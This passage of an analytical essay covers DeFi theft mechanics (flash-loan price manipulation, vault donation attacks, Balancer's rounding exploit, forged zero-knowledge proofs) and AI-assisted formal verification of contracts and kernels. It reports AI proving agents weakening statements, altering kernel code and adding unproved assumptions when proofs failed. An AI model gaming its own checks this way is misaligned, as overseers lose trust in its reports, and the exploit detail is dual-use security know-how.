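For example, suppose an exchange pool holds $1 million and one million tokens, so each token costs $1. Like many DeFi exchanges, the pool keeps the product of its two balances constant. A thief borrows $1 million through a flash loan and spends it in the pool. The pool now holds $2 million, so its token balance must halve to 500,000, and the thief receives the other 500,000. The price has risen to $2 million/500,000, or $4.

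He then borrows from a lending service that reads its prices from this pool and accepts the token as collateral. The service values his tokens at $2 million and lends him 75% of that, or $1.5 million. He repays the flash loan, keeps about $500,000 before fees, and abandons the tokens. When the price returns to $1, the lending service is left with $500,000 of collateral for a $1.5 million loan.

Every contract in this example follows its own rules. The flaw is that the lending service relies on a price that someone can change with a single large trade, so an agent that studied each contract separately might miss it. An agent that understood the connection would also have to arrange the loan and the trades. Peng, Wu and Zhou's agents had trouble with this kind of work and failed in all 110 attempts.

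An attacker can profit from a false price without a flash loan. In December 2026, an attacker forged a price update to Hydration, a DeFi blockchain. Because Hydration relied on outside price data, it then valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars. He borrowed against it and took $2.23 million. Hydration paused its network and offered him a 10% bounty, but he had already moved some of the money to Ethereum.

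Composability doesn't seem to make the average theft larger. *Mapping the DeFi crime landscape* (2023), which covers crimes from 2017 to 2022, records 298 events involving individual DeFi services, with $2.6 billion in losses, and 107 involving combinations of services, with $925 million. Both averages are close to $9 million per event. Attacks on combinations were fairly common, but attacks on individual services caused most of the losses. The Truebit and Aztec thefts also exploited flaws within a single service.

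In DeFi, one transaction can use a flaw in one contract to take money from several others. Shared open-source libraries create a similar danger, since one flaw can affect thousands of programs, but the attacker usually has to find each installation, reach it and run the exploit again. Some owners will have patched the flaw, and others may have settings that stop the attack.

Copied code in DeFi is closer to an ordinary library, because the thief has to attack each copy. In early 2026, a thief exploited a service called Veil, whose developers hadn't properly completed the set-up for its zero-knowledge proofs. zkSecurity reports that a member of its team recognized a similar problem in Foom, another project. He and another white-hat took funds from Foom's contracts before a thief could, rescuing roughly $1.5 million. The public attack on Veil gave both thieves and defenders the information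 they needed, but the defenders had to act as quickly as the thieves.

Many small copies of a contract can also be worth attacking together. The Defiant reports that thieves took $7.3 million from about 1,400 pools connected to DxSale, a service for locking up tokens. That is about $5,200 per pool, less than the $6,000 break-even value for a contract that needs its own search, but reusing one exploit removes most of the search cost.

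AI agents can make attacks on ordinary shared software more like this. The PaperCut operator's agents still had to break into each organization, but they compromised 11 in 26 seconds. If agents can handle the differences between installations, having to attack each organization separately will protect fewer of them. Patching quickly would still help, because each owner can close the flaw without waiting for the others.

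The table compares the evidence on the four differences. The third column rates how well it isolates the effect of each one.

| Difference | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence | Closest ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public source | Makes flaws cheaper to find, but also attracts honest reviewers | Moderate: a controlled test supports the cost effect, but past thefts may have influenced the models | Open-source programs |
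| Unchangeable deployment | Leaves known flaws open, but removes administrative keys that thieves could steal | Fairly strong: the Balancer pools and Aztec's history agree, though there are few close comparisons | Devices that never receive updates |
| Instant pseudonymous payout | Probably makes theft more attractive | Weak: freezes and returns are too rare to test deterrence | Selling an exploit to a broker, although the seller must first find a buyer |
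| Composability | Supplies money for attacks and lets one flaw affect several services | Moderate for how attacks work, weak for total losses | Shared libraries, although attackers must reach each installation separately |

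## What formal verification has and has not prevented in DeFi

Formal verification can expose a contract's flaws before launch, while its developers can still fix them. But a proof covers only the properties in its specification, and it is easy to leave out the important one, even for a contract with a few lines of arithmetic.

### A theft that leaves the proof intact

A vault is a contract that pools deposits and gives each depositor shares. The first depositor gets one share per unit. After that, a deposit of a units earns

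a × (total shares)/(total assets)

shares, rounded down to a whole number.

Suppose an attacker deposits 1 unit in an empty vault and receives 1 share. He then donates 10,000 units, for which he gets no shares, so his one share is worth 10,001 units. A victim deposits 15,000. The formula gives 15,000/10,001, or about 1.5 shares, which the contract rounds down to 1. The vault now holds 25,001 units and has two shares, so the attacker can redeem his for 12,500. He put in 10,001, so he gains 2,499, and the victim loses the same amount.

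An obvious property to prove about a vault is that the total number of shares always equals the sum of everyone's holdings. This holds throughout this theft, as does a stronger property, that no deposit or withdrawal lowers the value of a share. A share's value rises from 1 unit to 10,001 with the donation, to 12,500.5 with the victim's deposit, and to 12,501 by the end. Neither property guarantees that depositors can withdraw roughly what they put in.

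In *You Can Formally Verify Your Smart Contract Today. Here's How*, Park had an AI agent prove properties of a simple vault using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The agent first failed to prove that a share's value never falls, and instead found a case where it does. If everyone withdraws but rounding leaves one unit behind, the next depositor gets shares at the starting rate. Park fixed this with "virtual offsets", which add a small constant to each of the vault's totals of assets and shares, as if there were always a share that nobody could redeem. The agent then completed the proof in about 150 lines.

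The repair also makes the donation attack unprofitable, but it doesn't fully protect the victim. With one phantom share and one phantom unit, the victim in the example gets 2 shares and can redeem them for 12,501, so he still loses 2,499. The attacker gets back only 6,250 of his 10,001. An attacker willing to lose money could still hurt depositors this way.

In *When the Proof Refuses, You're Looking at an Attack*, Park then asked for a proof of the missing property, which is that the fraction of a deposit lost always stays below ε, the largest fraction the depositor is willing to lose. The agent could not prove this because it is false. If one share costs more than the whole deposit, the depositor gets no shares and loses everything. The agent could prove the property only by assuming that the price of a share is at most P and the deposit is at least (P + 1)/ε.

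In the example with offsets, the donation raises the price to 5,001. A depositor would need to deposit at least 5,002/0.01, or 500,200 units, to be sure of losing no more than 1%. Most tokens divide into a billion billion units, so ordinary deposits easily meet the second condition unless somebody has inflated the price. The hard part is keeping the price below P. Morpho, a lending service, does this in one of its vaults by limiting how fast the price can rise.

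The attack on Lazy Summer shows how the first condition can fail long after launch. Verichains' *Lazy Summer Hack Analysis* describes an attacker who borrowed about $66 million through flash loans, raised the vault's recorded value with a donation, and redeemed shares for other depositors' money. The donation went to an investment strategy that the team had closed to new deposits but that still counted toward the share price. Zealynx points out that a management decision created the opening, and that nobody had changed the deposit code. A proof that assumed a limit on the share price would still have been correct, but its assumption would no longer have held.

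### What reviewers had checked at Balancer

The attacker who took more than $120 million from Balancer in November 2025 also exploited rounding, in code that several firms had reviewed and one had formally verified in part. Balancer's pools convert all amounts to a common scale before calculating a price, and the conversion always rounded down. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, give an example from the attacker's transaction. The attacker asked for 17 units of a token with a conversion factor of about 1.058. The pool should have counted 17.99 units but counted 17, about 5.5% too few, so it charged too little. On 17 whole tokens, which is 17 billion billion units, the same rounding would lose less than one unit.

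The attacker therefore had to shrink the pool until single units mattered. In these pools, traders could swap the pool's own shares for the tokens in it, and Balancer let them owe shares until the end of a batch of swaps. The attacker borrowed shares this way, swapped them for nearly all the tokens, and then made dozens of tiny swaps that each slightly reduced the calculated value of a share. Once shares were cheap, the attacker bought enough to settle the debt and kept the remaining tokens. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the final loss at over $125 million, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

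The main reviewers have published their own accounts. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says that the security firm reported the same flaw four years earlier, in a different type of pool, but marked its severity as "undetermined" because it could not tell whether anyone could exploit it. Another security firm, Certora, had proved properties of the stable pools in 2022, and its *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains why those proofs missed the flaw.

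| Review | What it covered | Why it didn't prevent the theft |
|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, February–March 2021 | Early stable and weighted pools | The vulnerable pools didn't exist yet |
| OpenZeppelin, August–September 2021 | Changes to the stable pools and their mathematics | New types of pool were outside the agreed scope |
| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | Linear pools | Found the rounding flaw but could not show that it was exploitable |
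| Certora, 2022 | Stable pools, partly by formal proof | The proved properties didn't restrict rounding |
| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | The type of pool that the attacker later robbed | The mathematical library was outside the agreed scope |

Certora had proved that users' shares never add up to more than the recorded total and that nobody can create shares without adding assets to the pool. Nothing in its account suggests that the attacker broke either rule. Certora names two other properties that would have exposed the flaw: a trader should never gain by swapping one token for another and back, and no user's action should lower the value of a share.

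The second of these properties held throughout the vault theft. Checking it would have exposed the Balancer attack but not the donor's, which would have violated a guarantee for depositors. Proving one sensible property therefore gives little assurance against the next theft, even when both thefts depend on rounding.

Even allowing for hindsight, the right property to verify was not obscure. Trail of Bits had seen the rounding problem and written Balancer a guide to rounding directions in 2021. The programmers had noted in a code comment that the rounding was harmless only if nobody changed how the conversion factor worked, and Brener and colleagues found that developers made that change in July 2021. Another firm had the tools to prove the problem absent, but nobody had the job of combining those tools with what Trail of Bits and the programmers knew. Each firm has a reason to explain why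 it wasn't to blame, but their accounts are consistent.

Writing down the missing properties might not have been enough either, because even a small contract's arithmetic can be hard to verify. Certora had simplified the pools' mathematics to make its proofs manageable, and it acknowledges that this can hide small rounding errors. For Balancer's next version, which the flaw didn't affect, Certora did check that swapping back and forth never makes a profit. The new vault was still too complex for its prover, so it proved the property for a simplified pool and added ordinary tests.

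According to Rekt's *Balancer* (2025), 27 other projects had copied the vulnerable code, and copycat attacks began within 53 minutes. A better specification in 2022 could have protected those projects too, if they had copied the repaired version.

### Failures outside the proof

A proof can also be correct and establish the right property but cover only part of the system. For example, a proof of a zero-knowledge system's main program might leave out several of the system's other parts.

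Many of these systems need a "trusted setup", in which participants use secret random numbers to generate public parameters and then destroy the numbers. Anyone who kept all of them could forge proofs. Veil and Foom, the services that lost money or needed rescue in early 2026, had skipped the last step. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* works through the consequences. To check a proof made of three values A, B and C, the contract tests whether

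e(A, B) = e(α, β) × e(x, γ) × e(C, δ).

x represents the public details of the transaction, and the Greek letters are parameters from the setup. The function e combines two points on elliptic curves, and if γ and δ are the same, the last two terms merge into e(x + C, γ). The software starts with γ and δ equal, and the final step is supposed to make them different. Veil's and Foom's developers never ran that step. An attacker could therefore choose C = −x, which makes the merged term equal to 1, and set A and B to the public values α and β. The two sides would then be equal even though the attacker had proved nothing.

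The attacker used this to empty Veil with 29 false withdrawals of 0.1 ether each. A formal proof that Veil's program was correct would not have helped, because the mistake was in the parameters. zkSecurity admits that the same thing could have happened to a project it had audited, since audits often leave out deployment. It also reports that a very simple AI prompt detects the flaw immediately.

The flaw in Zcash's Orchard pool was deeper. Orchard uses similar zero-knowledge proofs to hide who pays whom and how much, although Zcash is not a smart contract. A "circuit", a long list of equations, defines what each proof must show. BlockSec (2026) explains that the circuit was missing one equation that should have forced a calculation to use the correct point on an elliptic curve, so a cheat could substitute a different point.

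*The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that a flaw in Zcash's Orchard protocol would have let anyone who knew about it create unlimited counterfeit coins without detection. The flaw had been there since May 2022, and many expert cryptographers had missed it. Hornby found it on 29 May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. Zcash's developers completed an emergency fix within four days. Because Orchard hides amounts, nobody can tell from the cryptography whether anyone had already used the flaw. Wilcox and colleagues think earlier use is unlikely, mainly because so few people had the skill to find the flaw.

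One of the two Aztec thefts that June also came from a missing equation, according to zkSecurity, but there nobody could repair the code.

Orchard's case supports formal verification, since an attempt to prove that the flawed circuit enforced Zcash's rules should have failed. Six days after the fix, two zkSecurity consultants began a one-week audit and produced a Lean proof covering the whole main circuit. zkSecurity (2026) acknowledges that the consultants translated the circuit into Lean by hand, with AI help, and that no tool checks that the translation matches the real code. The proof could therefore apply to a slightly different circuit.

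They also didn't review every specification that the AI wrote. One of Orchard's components, a hash function, let a cheat choose part of the result when the input was empty, which should have made the component's proof fail. The AI avoided the problem by writing a version that accepts only non-empty inputs. Orchard never hashes empty inputs, so the main proof still stands, but another project that relied on the component's proof could be vulnerable.

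Lean rejects false proofs, but an AI that can't prove a statement may change the statement. This complicates Park's argument that an AI's lies don't matter when Lean checks its proofs. To catch such changes, Park's method has a person read every theorem carefully and ignore the proofs. That is manageable for a small vault, but a large circuit has many lower-level specifications, and the consultants had time to review only the top one properly.

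A circuit can be formally verified while the code around it remains vulnerable. *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)* (Singh, 2026) reports three bugs in the code that supplies random values to a formally verified circuit. One let someone reuse an old proof with different public data.

zkSecurity concludes that specifications need adversarial review, just as code does. A reviewer should look for attacks that the specification permits, question the proof's assumptions, and check that the deployed program is the one somebody proved. zkSecurity sells this kind of work, but Balancer and the hash function are good reasons to think it is right.

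An easy way to do this review would be to plant flaws in the code on purpose and check whether the proofs still pass. Trail of Bits recommends planting flaws to evaluate tests, and it could work for proofs too. If Certora's proofs for Balancer passed whichever way the code rounded, this check would have shown in 2022 that the specification didn't cover rounding. AI agents could plant thousands of flaws, although they might not include the ones that matter.

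### How much perfect proofs could save

A perfect specification and proof for every contract could have prevented at most about 17% of the losses that Immunefi counted up to November. *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (Basis Desk, 2026) reports that $7.3 billion of the $8.84 billion total came from breaches of infrastructure and private keys, which leaves $1.54 billion that contract proofs might have prevented.

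This ceiling depends heavily on October, when losses reached $6.48 billion. If all of October's losses came from infrastructure and keys, the other ten months lost about $2.4 billion, and the ceiling for those months would be around 65%. That is probably far too high, because the $1.54 billion must include other losses unrelated to contract code. Other counts that leave out October suggest a much lower ceiling for the industry as a whole, but a much higher one for DeFi alone.

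| Losses | Source of the count | Most that contract proofs could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All cryptocurrency, January–November 2026 | Immunefi | 17% |
| All cryptocurrency, first half of 2026 | TRM Labs | 24% |
| All cryptocurrency, first half of 2026 | CertiK | 12% |
| All cryptocurrency, November 2026 | CertiK | 23% |
| DeFi services only, 2025 | Immunefi | 89% |

The November figure comes from *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) and excludes only those wallet breaches. DeepStrike reports that Immunefi attributed 89% of DeFi losses to faulty "protocol logic". The 17% is therefore a fair estimate of how much less cryptocurrency thieves would steal. The 89% is more relevant to somebody deciding whether to deposit money in a DeFi service, though it could be very different in a year with a theft like KelpDAO's.

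KelpDAO's contract worked as intended, so it would have passed formal verification. According to Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026), the attacker had to compromise only one outside signer. A formal model of the whole bridge could have included compromised signers, and would then have shown that one was enough. Contract proofs can therefore prevent fewer exploits than formal methods in general. Runtime Verification sells such modelling, but a careful person could have found the same weakness with a diagram.

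The ceiling also assumes that a thief who can't exploit a contract gives up. The Block reports that Immunefi already sees attackers moving from contract code to keys and infrastructure. If proofs made contracts much harder to exploit, some thieves would probably switch to those targets, and the savings would be smaller than these percentages suggest.

Proofs could do more to reduce the number of incidents, since contract exploits made up 60% of TRM Labs' count for the first half of 2026. But most of these exploits were small, and small projects have the least reason to pay for a proof. If one contract in a thousand has a profitable flaw, as Gervais and Zhou assume, a perfect proof of a contract that holds $200,000 saves $200 on average. A perfect proof is worth $1.2 million to a project with a 1% chance of losing $120 million.

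### Whether verification has kept pace

Few projects use formal verification. Devcon's *Formal Verification in the Ethereum Protocol* (2024), a conference panel notice, said it had "yet to see wide adoption". Nearly two years later, zkSecurity still described it as specialized and expensive, even for projects that take security seriously. Expectations have risen nonetheless. Bankless (2026) reported in May that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, expected AI-assisted verification to become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity. Christopher, in *Crypto's Formal Verification Moment*, expects a small core of proved components, such as bridges and token accounting, surrounded by unproved code.

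Projects that use formal verification usually apply it to small, critical parts. *Formal verification of Pectra system contracts with Halmos* (Park) describes checks on contracts that Ethereum added in a major upgrade, which were written in a low-level language without the usual safety checks. StarkWare, which builds zero-knowledge systems, wrote some privacy features only after validating the design in Lean. A verification contest for the lending service Blend covered only the module that insures its lending pools (Security Boulevard, 2025). A project can therefore truthfully advertise formal verification when most of its code has no proof, so counting "verified" projects would overstate adoption.

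AI has sharply reduced the work needed to write proofs. Park says that proofs for large projects used to take several years of skilled work. His agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, needed only a request and a clear statement of the theorem. When he ran the same experiment six months earlier, he had to help with difficult steps. The Orchard audit shows that experts can now cover a complicated circuit, at least roughly, in a week. Researchers are also trying to combine writing contracts with proving them correct. *Towards Trustworthy Smart Contract Synthesis* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a group of AI agents that write contracts and verify them in Lean.

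Attackers still seem to be ahead. In November 2025, agents could exploit more than half of the recent contracts in SCONE-bench, around the time Park's agent was getting stuck on a simple vault. The exploits worked on copies of real contracts, whereas Park's proofs are about a simplified model in Lean, and he acknowledges that nothing yet connects them to the deployed bytecode. Attackers can test on a fork whether an exploit makes money, but defenders have no similar test of whether a specification is complete.

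The proofs also come too late for many contracts, because an owner who can't change the code can do little about a failed proof. For the next few years, AI-written proofs will probably help new contracts much more than the old ones that attackers have begun to search.

The best evidence that proofs work would be a lower loss rate among contracts that have them, but there doesn't seem to be a good count. A count would have to include which contracts had proofs, what the proofs covered, and how much money each contract held. Even then, the comparison would be hard to interpret. Teams that pay for proofs also tend to pay for audits and bounties, which makes proofs look more effective than they are, but these teams also tend to hold more money, which attracts better attackers and makes proofs look less effective.

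The version of Balancer with the 2022 proofs suffered one of the largest thefts of 2025, but it also held enough money to be worth months of an expert attacker's time. The next version, for which Certora had checked a better property, escaped. But Balancer's developers had also simplified its design and fixed the rounding directions throughout, so the proof may not be why it escaped.

The small number of verified projects also makes their record hard to interpret. Suppose 50 large projects have proofs, and each has a 2% chance of being robbed in a given year, the same as similar projects without proofs. There is a 36% chance that none of the 50 is robbed that year. Verification would then look like a success even though it had made no difference, while a single theft the size of Balancer's would make it look like a disaster.

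A more practical approach is to check, for each theft, whether the attacker broke a property that had been proved about the deployed code. Balancer's attacker apparently didn't, and the zero-knowledge failures came from missing checks or unproved parts. This is decent evidence that the proofs themselves are reliable, though it comes from only a handful of cases. It also suggests that an AI attacker facing a proved contract should focus on finding what the specification left out.

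## Formal verification of ordinary critical software

Researchers proved a few ordinary programs correct years before Ethereum existed. Each proof took experts years of work, so very few programs have one. In 2026 two researchers and their AI agents proved a small operating-system kernel correct in 102 days. At that speed, proofs could cover much more critical software, if somebody can write the specifications.

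### seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is a microkernel, so it contains only the few functions that need full control of the hardware. Drivers and file systems run as separate programs, and the kernel keeps them apart. By 2009 researchers had proved that seL4's C code matches its specification. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the effort at 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives 20 person-years, or half a working day per line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4, counts about 25 person-years, but that includes designing and writing the kernel and inventing new tools.

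The proof rules out attacks that crash the kernel or make it use memory outside its limits. Later proofs showed that seL4 can keep one program from reading or changing another's data. In 2021 DARPA, the US military's research agency, challenged hackers at a conference to take over a drone that ran seL4, and nobody did. That is encouraging, but a conference lasts only a few days, and AI agents can spend much longer looking for flaws. Heiser also lists what the proofs don't cover, including kernels that run on several processor cores, secrets that leak through timing, and faulty hardware.

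CompCert is a C compiler proved, in the proof language Rocq, to preserve the meaning of the programs it translates. In 2011 researchers tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. According to a passage that the seL4 project quotes, they found errors in every other compiler's middle stages, where most optimization happens, but none in CompCert's after about six CPU-years of testing. They also found bugs in CompCert's front end, which reads the source code, but that part had no proof, as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* points out.

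Proofs of this kind stayed rare because, for most systems, bugs cost less than a proof. Size was also an obstacle, since mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification 1,000 times as large as seL4's would take a million times the work. Dividing it into 1,000 independent modules could in theory reduce that to 1,000 times the work, or 11,000 person-years, but the parts of a real kernel depend on each other.

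### Proofs written by AI agents

The earlier models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash completed only 38% of the proofs for a verified file system, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026).

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a much more ambitious project, which used agents running on Claude to verify xv6, a Unix-like kernel written for teaching. At 6,657 lines, xv6 is slightly smaller than seL4, but it includes a file system and runs on several processor cores, which makes it harder to verify. The proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq and covers the compiled kernel and a few user programs, running on a detailed model of a RISC-V processor. For example, if someone types a command to print "hello world", the machine can print only those words or one of a few listed errors,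 however the cores divide the work.

The researchers spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, not counting rented computers and their own time. The flat subscription price also understates the cost of running the models. The agents reread about 172 billion tokens (small pieces of text) from stored input, which alone would cost $86,000 at an assumed 50 cents per million. Still, two people working for 102 days is less than one person-year. The comparison with seL4 is not quite fair, because seL4's proofs show that one process can't leak data to another and the xv6 proof doesn't.

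*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates a much higher cost for seL4 itself. At one agent's average price of $12.60 per problem, proving seL4's 70,000–140,000 goals would cost $0.9–1.8 million, about the same as 11 person-years at $150,000 each. The gap between this estimate and the xv6 figures suggests that the cost depends heavily on how people organize and pay for the agents.

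The agents also needed supervision. When one could not prove a buggy function correct, it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around the problem. Another proof was supposed to show that files survive a power cut. Rocq accepted it because it was valid, but the statement it proved was useless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. The agents had recorded this assumption in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

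Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved certain security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

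The specifications came from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test tries only some of the possible inputs, but Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

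These proofs cover the libraries as compiled for RISC-V, but most PCs and servers use x86 processors. The repaired source code helps everyone, but strictly speaking the proofs don't cover the programs most people run. That gap may close soon. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof, made with frontier models and expert guidance, that covers a complete x86 Linux program from start to finish.

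Agents can also write new code and its proof together. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents produced nearly all of a 77,700-line collection that includes encryption, secure network connections and a parser for the certificates that identify websites. One encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less work than proof by hand, though this rests on one comparison. For most of the collection, the proofs show that the code runs without errors such as overflows, but not that it computes the right result.

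### Longer proofs and harder specifications

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that agents can now write very long proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. Computers did most of the checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

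But Alpöge didn't have to write the specification, because experts had already put a carefully checked statement of the hypothesis into Lean's mathematical library. Two tools confirmed that his theorem had the same statement. Software rarely comes with such a statement. To understand exactly what Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved about xv6, a reader would need to read about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus a model of the processor more than 21,000 lines long.

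The definitions can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model with a real processor and two other reference systems and found 35 discrepancies. For instance, their model disk always carried out requests in order, while a widely used emulator sometimes reordered them. They corrected the model and the proof, but the tests could not cover every possible difference.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling have replaced proof-writing as the main difficulty. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with both, but the xv6 project supports their conclusion. When people can generate specifications automatically, as Anthropic did from fuzz tests, agents need much less help. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, a program generated the specifications for translating 1,276 textbook statements from one proof language to another. Models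 completed 97% of the work unaided, and people spent about two days on six difficult statements.

### Testing lean-zip

The compression library lean-zip shows what a proof written by AI can do for a program that reads strangers' files. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how it began. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used C library, in Lean. The new version passed the old one's tests, and the agents then proved its main property. If C compresses data x at level ℓ and D decompresses it, then

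D(C(x, ℓ)) = x

for every x smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, or one gigabyte. The size limit was a by-product of how the AI built the proof. By June, according to Lean (2026), a revised theorem let the caller choose the limit.

This property is clear and useful, but it guarantees little about security. Two programs that copied their input unchanged would satisfy it. An attacker's file also may not come from the compressor, so the theorem doesn't cover how D handles a deliberately damaged file.

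*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program with correctness proofs in Lean. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code had proofs, then told it to look for flaws. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105.8 million runs in total, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, although such errors have been found for decades in C programs that read compressed files.

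It did find two faults elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs. The reader took the size of each compressed file from a header in the ZIP archive without checking it. A 156-byte archive could therefore list a size of several exabytes, and the program would crash when it tried to allocate that much memory.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, as the price did in the Truebit contract. The program could then write far more data than the reserved space could hold. A huge size in a ZIP header could trigger this fault too. Checking that size against the archive's length would therefore have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, but other Lean programs would still have had the faulty runtime.

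The clean result is partly due to Lean itself. Like Rust, Lean is a memory-safe language, so it normally prevents programs from using memory outside their limits. A careful Rust version without any proofs might have done equally well in this test. The proofs add assurance that the library returns the right data, which matters a lot to users but less to attackers.

### Easier properties, larger programs

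Ordinary software has an advantage over DeFi because some of its most valuable properties are simple to state. Memory safety means the same thing for a font reader and a mail server, so one specification can serve thousands of programs. The vault and Balancer's pools each needed their own properties specified, and the most important one was easy to leave out.

However, proofs of simple properties miss many flaws. One of Philipp's agents wrote a program for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The program mixed up the order of two values when it calculated the encryption keys. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order, and the connection appeared to work until the program exchanged its first encrypted message with a standard SSH server. In a hospital's records system, the missing specification might be a rule about which staff may open which files, and only the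 hospital can say what that rule should be.

Ordinary programs are also much larger than contracts, and nobody knows yet whether the square law that Heiser describes also holds for AI agents. For a kernel 1,000 times the size of xv6, the subscriptions would cost $3 million if cost grew in proportion to size, and $3 billion if it grew with the square of size. Anthropic's 180 million lines don't settle the question, because they consist of many separate proofs about fairly small programs. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that several models took about 20 minutes to prove strong properties of a table used in decompression, but warns that the effort may scale poorly in larger systems.

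Ordinary software also keeps changing. A team that can't change its contract has to prove it only once, while a browser's developers would have to repair their proofs with every release. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times, each time for a new version of xv6. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time, and the longest took about 12 hours, partly because the new code had an extra check. Owners take a median of 43 days to install important fixes, so a 35-minute delay would hardly matter, but a 12-hour delay might if attackers were already using the flaw. The researchers doubt anyone would have updated the proofs by hand after every compilation, because the work would have been so tedious.

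Some attacks would succeed against both smart contracts and ordinary software, however good the proofs were. A formally verified login program will admit a thief who has the right password, just as KelpDAO's contract accepted a message with the right approval. An administrator can also leave a verified server open to the internet with its default settings. Contract proofs could have prevented at most about 17% of cryptocurrency losses in 2026 up to November, and there is no comparable figure for ordinary software.

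### Proof, isolation or faster patching

Galois finds Mozilla's 423 fixes in one month alarming, since attackers with the same tools could have found those bugs first. It argues that defenders who only find and patch bugs will fall behind attackers, and that they should instead prove correct the code that protects memory, controls access and handles encryption. Galois says such a proof would remove the need for further patches.

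That goes too far, since developers would still have to fix missing properties and update the proof when the code changed. Proved software also has to be installed, so it wouldn't help a refrigeration controller that no longer receives updates. Galois's argument is strongest for devices that manufacturers haven't sold yet because, as with new smart contracts, a proof can remove flaws that nobody will be able to patch later.

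Buterin is also optimistic about proofs, but expects them to cover less of each system. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes his proposal for a small, highly secure, formally verified core, with less important code sandboxed around it. seL4 already supports this design. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, can run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, so an attacker who takes over the driver can't take over the rest.

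The weakness of Buterin's design is that valuable things often sit outside the core. An attacker who controls a webmail page can read the victim's mail without leaving the browser's sandbox, and one who breaks into a file-transfer program already has access to the files. Isolation limits how far an attack can spread, so it helps most when the first program compromised contains little worth stealing.

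There is a good case for spending the money on simpler defences. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws, of which 70 are memory errors. Rewriting it in a memory-safe language removes those 70. A full proof removes them and 20 of the others, but costs ten times as much, so the rewrite removes nearly eight times as many flaws per dollar. The owner would do better to rewrite the program and spend the money saved on isolating it and installing patches faster.

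AI has weakened the case for rewriting old code in a memory-safe language. Anthropic's proofs dealt with memory errors in existing C libraries without a rewrite, which can introduce new bugs or run more slowly. The experimental Lean decompressor that ImperialViolet describes is ten times slower than the standard program. For new code, a memory-safe language is still the obvious first step, because it takes little extra work at that stage and protects even the code that nobody verifies. Faster patching helps with every kind of known flaw, including those a specification would have missed, but it can't stop an attacker who finds a flaw before the developers do.

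### Where to start

De Moura would begin with cryptography, then core libraries such as compression, storage engines, parsers and network protocols, and compilers. That order makes sense for rebuilding software from the foundations up. Someone trying to stop attacks should give more weight to how many machines an exploit would reach, whether strangers can send data to the program, and how long its owners take to patch. The best place to start is a program where all three make an attack more dangerous and the property to be proved is easy to state.

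| Component | What to prove | Reason to do it early |
|---|---|---|
| Parsers, decompressors and network protocols | No input can cause a memory error or crash | Strangers supply the input, one exploit can work on many machines, and fuzz tests already supply specifications |
| Access checks in remote-access and file-transfer software | Nobody reaches protected functions without permission | Criminals repeatedly attack these products, and one break-in can expose many files |
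| Microkernels and the software that separates virtual machines | A program can't read or change another's memory | They limit the damage from all the code that has no proof |
| Start-up and update software in long-lived devices | The device accepts only genuine updates | A flaw here can be impossible to repair after sale |
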